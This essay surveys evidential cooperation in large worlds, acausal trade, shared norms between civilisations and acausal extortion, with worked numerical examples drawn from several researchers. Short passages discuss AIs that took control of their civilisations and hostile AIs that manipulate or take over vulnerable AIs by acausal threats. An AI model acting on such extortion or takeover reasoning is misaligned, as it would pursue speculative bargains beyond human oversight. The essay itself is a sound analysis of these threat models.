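Suppose that of every 100 civilisations that reason this way, 60 want less suffering and 40 want art. With Oesterheld's ratio, each can produce either one unit of what it wants or 100 units of what the other group wants. If they all serve themselves, they relieve 60 units of suffering and make 40 units of art. If they all help the other group, they relieve 4,000 units of suffering and make 6,000 units of art.

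The suffering-reducers could be badly wrong about the proportions and still gain. If only 4 of the 100 were art-lovers, cooperation would relieve 400 units of suffering instead of 96. The suffering-reducers would lose only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100 wanted art. By contrast, a reward meant for one particular hostile AI loses nearly all its value if the survivors can't tell that AI from a million others.

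The agents who receive help needn't be the ones who give it. The suffering-reducers might help art-lovers who have no means of helping anyone. Oesterheld argues that this is still worthwhile, because it is evidence that some other civilisation is helping suffering-reducers who can't help in return. But he thinks only help for other superrational cooperators counts, so values held only by agents who would never cooperate get no weight.

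He accepts that people know too little about distant values to settle many practical questions, such as whether ECL favours legalising marijuana or abolishing the death penalty. He recommends ordinary cooperation, moral reflection and other measures that would suit many value systems. He also wants to make sure that humanity's descendants practise ECL, since they should be better at working out what distant agents want.

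### When large numbers help

Having many partners doesn't automatically make cooperation easier. Suppose 1,001 civilisations can each give up 1,000 units to provide 3,000 units to one other civilisation chosen at random. If everyone gives, each receives 3,000 on average, so the average d must exceed one third, as in the invented trade between two. But if each gift is worth 300 units to every one of the other 1,000 civilisations, each can receive 300,000 in total, so the average d need only exceed 1/300.

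A large population therefore helps most when many agents value the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) calls such things consensus goods. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. But if everyone chooses the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, and ends up a thousand times better off.

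Ordinary cooperation is difficult here because each owner would prefer everyone else to switch. Under ECL, an owner who keeps a galaxy for simulations has evidence that correlated owners do the same, so free-riding no longer looks attractive. Even a weak correlation can make switching the better choice. If d is 1 per cent for each of a million other owners who share only the consensus values, switching is worth about 10,000 on a scale where keeping the galaxy is worth 1,000.

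Forethought's argument depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share one's consensus values to those who share one's personal values. Forethought thinks this ratio could exceed 10³⁰, because there are so many possible minds and so few would value simulations of one particular person.

### Whether agents with different values decide alike

All of this works only if an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of agents with different values. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values. In that case, suffering-reducers who make art mainly learn that other suffering-reducers are making art too. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences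 either.

Buhler makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), which he notes may not reflect his current views. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. A person's beliefs can depend on their mood or on who tells them something, so even the same person on two different days might not meet these conditions. Buhler expects two minds that match this closely to have a common origin, as two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually do.

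He concludes that the agents correlated with a given person either share that person's values or have values that are very hard to predict. Finding out what the second group wants would take simulations accurate enough to track tiny chance events. If he is right, ECL needs detailed modelling after all, and someone who tries to help distant values without it will probably help the wrong ones.

How damaging this is depends on how much an agent can do for others. In the example with 60 suffering-reducers and 40 art-lovers, a decision to make art costs a unit of relief for every suffering-reducer that does likewise. In return, it gains some number of units from every art-lover that does likewise. The decision pays if the correlation with art-lovers is high enough compared with the correlation among suffering-reducers:

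| Units produced for others per unit given up | Correlation with art-lovers must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% of the correlation among suffering-reducers |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.5% |

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden guesses that people are about a third as correlated with civilisations that don't share their values as with those that do, though he says he is "pretty clueless" about this. A third would be enough for the last two rows but not the first.

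His own model asks how much more people should value benefits to a random distant civilisation once they accept ECL. Let *f* be the average overlap between their values and those of such a civilisation, and let *r* be the relative correlation just described. ECL then multiplies the value of the benefit by

1 + *r*(1 − *f*)/*f*

With *r* at one third and *f* at 0.18, both guesses, the multiplier is about 2.5. Finnveden suspects that more thought would put it between 1.5 and 10. If *r* were only 0.01, the multiplier would be about 1.05, and ECL would change almost nothing.

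A bigger universe doesn't change this result, because the multiplier depends on proportions, which stay the same. Buhler mentions that the gains could still be large if there are a huge number of correlated agents, even if very few of them have different values. But the number of correlated agents who share one's values would grow by the same factor, and each of them also gives something up.

Forethought's ratio is much larger than Finnveden's because it compares a shared good with a purely personal one. Almost nobody else values simulations of a particular galaxy owner, so those who do hardly count. Suffering-reducers who care about suffering everywhere have many allies who would have to make the same sacrifice. ECL therefore gives the strongest reasons to selfish agents and much weaker ones to agents who already care about the whole universe. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely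 values correlate with ways of deciding, and so about the size of the ratio.

### Acting on a general resolution

One response is to make the decision as abstract as possible. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, suggests that agents commit to doing their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. Agents with very different aims might find this commitment equally natural and would be in much the same position when considering it.

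A commenter who called this "a huge crux" accepted that it was possible but doubted that people can bind themselves in this way. Suppose the suffering-reducers resolve to help others and, 20 years later, have to decide whether to fund an art project. By then they know the details of their situation, so their choice is evidence about others who face a similar choice with similar knowledge, but may no longer be evidence about everyone who once considered the general resolution. They could make themselves more likely to follow through, such as by spending time among people with other values. But it would be risky to change their values irreversibly because of an argument they might later reject.

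An updateless civilisation would fund the project because that was part of the policy it chose at the start. For other agents, ECL requires commitment just as one-to-one trade does, though it requires less information about partners.

### Shared norms instead of separate bargains

If agents can cooperate by reasoning about an abstract commitment, they might also agree on rules of conduct this way. Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that such agreements matter more than bargains between individual civilisations. Producing what one partner wants earns only that partner's reward. A civilisation would do better to work out what many others value and produce that, because they could all reward it.

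Critch goes further and imagines a society of civilisations that each have some influence over what the whole society values or tolerates. They might agree, for example, not to harm each other's regions and to refuse certain kinds of trade with any civilisation that broke the agreement. Critch thinks moral philosophers already do something like this when they ask which rules thoughtful beings would endorse. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries. One would require a civilisation to get another's consent before filling the other's region with copies of itself.

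*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, February 2026) explains how civilisations with no shared history might converge on such norms. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow without saying where or when, and the phone network fails. Critch expects both to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each wants the answer the other will find most obvious. If ten strangers join the game, he thinks a player should become more confident in that choice, because a large group's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's. Greater confidence makes people more willing to take part, and the larger group's choice is then even easier to predict.

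A population can be much easier to predict than a single civilisation. If each civilisation independently has a 60 per cent chance of preferring norm A to norm B, a forecast that one civilisation prefers A will be right 60 per cent of the time, while a forecast that most of 101 civilisations prefer A will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The forecaster needs no information about any particular civilisation.

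But knowing the popular answer doesn't always give an agent a reason to act on it. In the Paris game, everyone wants to go where the others go, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, both players may know that "cooperate" is the obvious answer and still do better by defecting. Convergence could settle the terms of cooperation, which the folk theorem for program games leaves open, and prevent clashes like the one between Kokotajlo's two AIs, which wanted different definitions of a fair share. But something else, such as correlation or the threat of losing trade, has to make agents keep to the norm.

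### Doubts about universal norms

Critics have questioned whether civilisations would converge on norms that people would recognise. One, responding to *Acausal normalcy*, pointed out that human morality reflects human biases and life on Earth, and suggested that most civilisations might have a norm against logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to humans. Another, responding to *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, doubted that "stealing is bad" would be an obvious rule everywhere, because advanced agents might rarely use the concept of stealing. Critch's argument works best for norms so general that any civilisation would think of them, and such norms may be little help in deciding what to do in a particular case.

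It is also unclear whose views count. Most civilisations may have lost control to AIs they built by accident, and those AIs would then dominate any society of this kind. A powerful agent has less to fear from others and so less reason to treat them well. Humans might be too primitive for the norms to protect, or might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals.

One commenter asked why civilisations would adopt norms when each could work out its ultimate values and then merge them with everyone else's, much as Oesterheld proposes. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable to others that might have exaggerated their preferences to get more than their share. The agents would first need to agree on how to merge and with whom, and he regards such agreements as norms about boundaries.

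Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms. He also distinguishes what really is good from what agents would call good if they were all trying to agree. A critic of his 2026 essay used that distinction against him, arguing that most beings would converge on the answer that one should follow one's own sense of morality.

### When contributors drop out

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a "double decrease" in acausal trade networks, in which fewer agents contribute and those who remain contribute less because they gain less. Suppose each member gives one unit for every member of the network. With 100 members, each gives 100 units and the total is 10,000. With 50 members, each gives 50 and the total is 2,500. The same effect makes a network more valuable as it grows.

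Armstrong lists several reasons why a network might be small. Agents could be so unusual that nobody can work out which ones exist. Their goals or ideas of fairness could be incompatible, and their designers might have made many of them unwilling to trade acausally. He thinks there may be so many agents that a lot of trade happens anyway, but also that trade probably needs such vast numbers, because the other agents "exist only in our heads" and a trader has to guess what they are like.

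The network could also lose contributors to free-riding. Correlation removes the incentive to free-ride only for agents who believe that others decide as they do. An agent that thinks its reasoning is unusual could take what the network provides and give nothing. To deter this, the others would have to predict each agent's conduct and reward it accordingly.

This problem came up in a discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a 2026 post by Tom Davidson. He argues that traders would want to simulate worlds like Earth, where people may soon be able to make binding deals. From these simulations, traders could learn who ends up with power and what those people value. Someone who ran such a simulation for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who wanted to trade.

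A commenter objected that there are too many civilisations to simulate, so traders could only simulate a sample and base their offers on its statistics. A civilisation would then have an incentive to accept benefits from traders that hadn't simulated it and give nothing in return. If enough civilisations did this, trade might break down.

The reply, apparently from Davidson, was that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each civilisation simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate it. A civilisation could choose to give only to those it saw giving to the civilisations they simulate. The reply called this a stable equilibrium but left open whether civilisations could reach it.

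The incentive to be generous depends little on whether each civilisation simulates a million others or only one. Suppose each gives up 1,000 units to produce 3,000, and divides these among the civilisations it has simulated and found to be generous. If all are generous and choose whom to simulate at random, each receives 3,000 on average in either case. With one simulation each, about 37 per cent would have no simulator and receive nothing, while some would receive 3,000 from each of several simulators. With a million each, nearly all would receive close to 3,000. A free-rider misses out on the same 3,000 on average either way, so a civilisation that cares only about averages could manage with a single simulation.

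Accuracy and random selection matter much more. If simulators mostly chose civilisations that were easy to model, the others would have little to lose by free-riding. Simulators also face a regress, because they can see how a civilisation treats those it simulates only after it has run simulations of its own. If each civilisation runs a million simulations, the second level alone contains a trillion. A single chain of simulations with a small chance of stopping at each step, as in two-player program games, would require far fewer.

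The reply also suggested a shortcut, in which a trader could insert its own world into the simulations its simulated partner runs. The partner would then be dealing with the trader without knowing it, which would guarantee that the trade goes both ways.

### Threatening everyone at once

A threatener could use statistics too. The art-lovers might adopt a policy of creating misery in their own region unless enough civilisations elsewhere make art. They would only need to know that many civilisations dislike misery wherever it occurs, and roughly how many would give in.

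Threatening a whole population is difficult because each target's answer has little effect on the outcome. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a target can refuse and hope that enough others give in. Giving in is also less attractive if the threatener may carry out the threat anyway because other targets refused.

Suppose the art-lovers will carry out their threat against 101 civilisations, making each lose 10,000, unless at least 51 of the civilisations pay 1,000 each. One civilisation's payment makes a difference only if exactly 50 of the other 100 pay. If each of those is equally likely to pay or refuse, and they decide independently, the chance of this is about 8 per cent. Paying 1,000 then saves a civilisation only 796 on average. If the others are more or less likely to pay than to refuse, the chance is even smaller, so a civilisation never gains by paying. Baumann's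 Bob, by contrast, would pay if the chance of punishment was above 10 per cent.

If the 101 civilisations reason alike, however, each one's refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too, which makes the harm much more likely. ECL would then remove the incentive to free-ride on others' compliance, just as it does for contributions to trade. But correlated civilisations could also refuse together, which would leave the threatener with nothing. They would then be in Bob's position, where refusing protects them only if the threatener can foresee it. Their refusal would be no easier to foresee than his, because a large population is easier to predict than an individual only if its members decide at least partly independently, and these civilisations would in effect be making one decision.

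To stop targets from free-riding, the threatener could punish only those that refuse. It would then need to predict each target separately and find something that each one values and the others don't. A trader that rewards individual conduct has to do the same.

### Refusers, allies and rival threateners

With Baumann's amounts, a threatener that can't tell payers from refusers gains only if more than a third of its targets would pay. A target that gives in therefore makes threats against others more profitable. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann adds that a target that gives in can lose much more than the original demand, because giving in encourages further threats.

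He expects most agents to favour measures against extortion, because extortion destroys more than it gains. This holds only while they are unsure whether they will be threateners or targets. Such measures are also a public good, so each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. A norm against giving in could plausibly be one of Critch's universal norms, but as with his other norms, agents may all endorse it and still make exceptions when they are the target.

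Targets that share values might retaliate together. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. Suppose she threatens them one at a time, demanding $100 from each and losing $50 whenever she carries out a threat. If the others do nothing, she gains as long as more than a third of them would pay. If all ten respond to any attack by together destroying $2,000 of her money, she loses $2,050 each time she carries out a threat, so more than 95 per cent would have to pay. Baumann wonders whether a single target might protect itself by splitting into many agents, though he isn't confident that this would work.

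Distant civilisations can refuse to trade with a threatener, though they can't destroy its property. Suppose a civilisation would gain 2,000 from trade, and threatening one target would gain it 850 on average. It would do better not to make the threat if its partners had more than about a 43 per cent chance of predicting the threat and excluding it. This deterrent weakens as the number of targets grows. Threatening three targets would gain it 2,550 on average, more than the 2,000 it could lose from trade. Exclusion also requires traders to predict how each partner treats third parties, which a network that relied only on statistics couldn't do.

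Several threateners might also compete for the same target. Baumann considers "threat auctions", in which each tries to outbid the others by threatening something worse. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some are more likely to carry out their threats. He tentatively thinks such auctions don't work well, because the target would lose more in total by giving in, which makes refusal more attractive. If ten threateners each demanded $1,000 from Bob, paying them all would cost him everything he was trying to protect, and if he paid only nine, the tenth could still carry out its threat.

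Competition between traders is much less of a problem. An agent with ten offers can accept the best one and turn down the other nine without ending up worse off than the default outcome. Competition therefore makes threats less effective but improves the terms that traders offer.

### Searching for the few who would pay

A high share of refusers protects a population only if threateners can't tell who would give in. Wei Dai worries that there may be vulnerable AIs elsewhere that others could manipulate or take over by acausal means, and that hostile AIs would compete with better-intentioned ones to do so. Vulnerable AIs might be worth seeking out even if they were rare.

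With Baumann's amounts, suppose only 5 per cent of targets would pay. Threatening everyone loses the threatener an average of $425 per target. But suppose it can recognise every payer and mistakes only 2 per cent of refusers for payers. For every 100 candidates, it gains $5,000 from the five payers and loses about $950 on the refusers it threatens, so it profits if examining each candidate costs less than about $40. If each payer would hand over a million dollars instead of a thousand, the threatener could spend almost $50,000 examining each candidate.

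A trader could search for rare partners in the same way, but would have to give something to each one it found, whereas a threatener gives nothing to a target that reliably gives in. The target must also know of the threat, so the most likely victims are AIs that look for trading partners and have no settled policy of refusing threats.

Fear of threats could also discourage trade. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Davidson's side could imagine that very few civilisations would trade acausally because of threats, but found it hard to believe that none would.

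Someone who replied to Wei Dai thought it unlikely that threateners would extort more than 5 per cent of the resources civilisations can use, weighted by how much people care about them. The same person guessed that the gains from trade would be worth about 10 per cent of the value of our universe, but was "wildly uncertain" about both figures.
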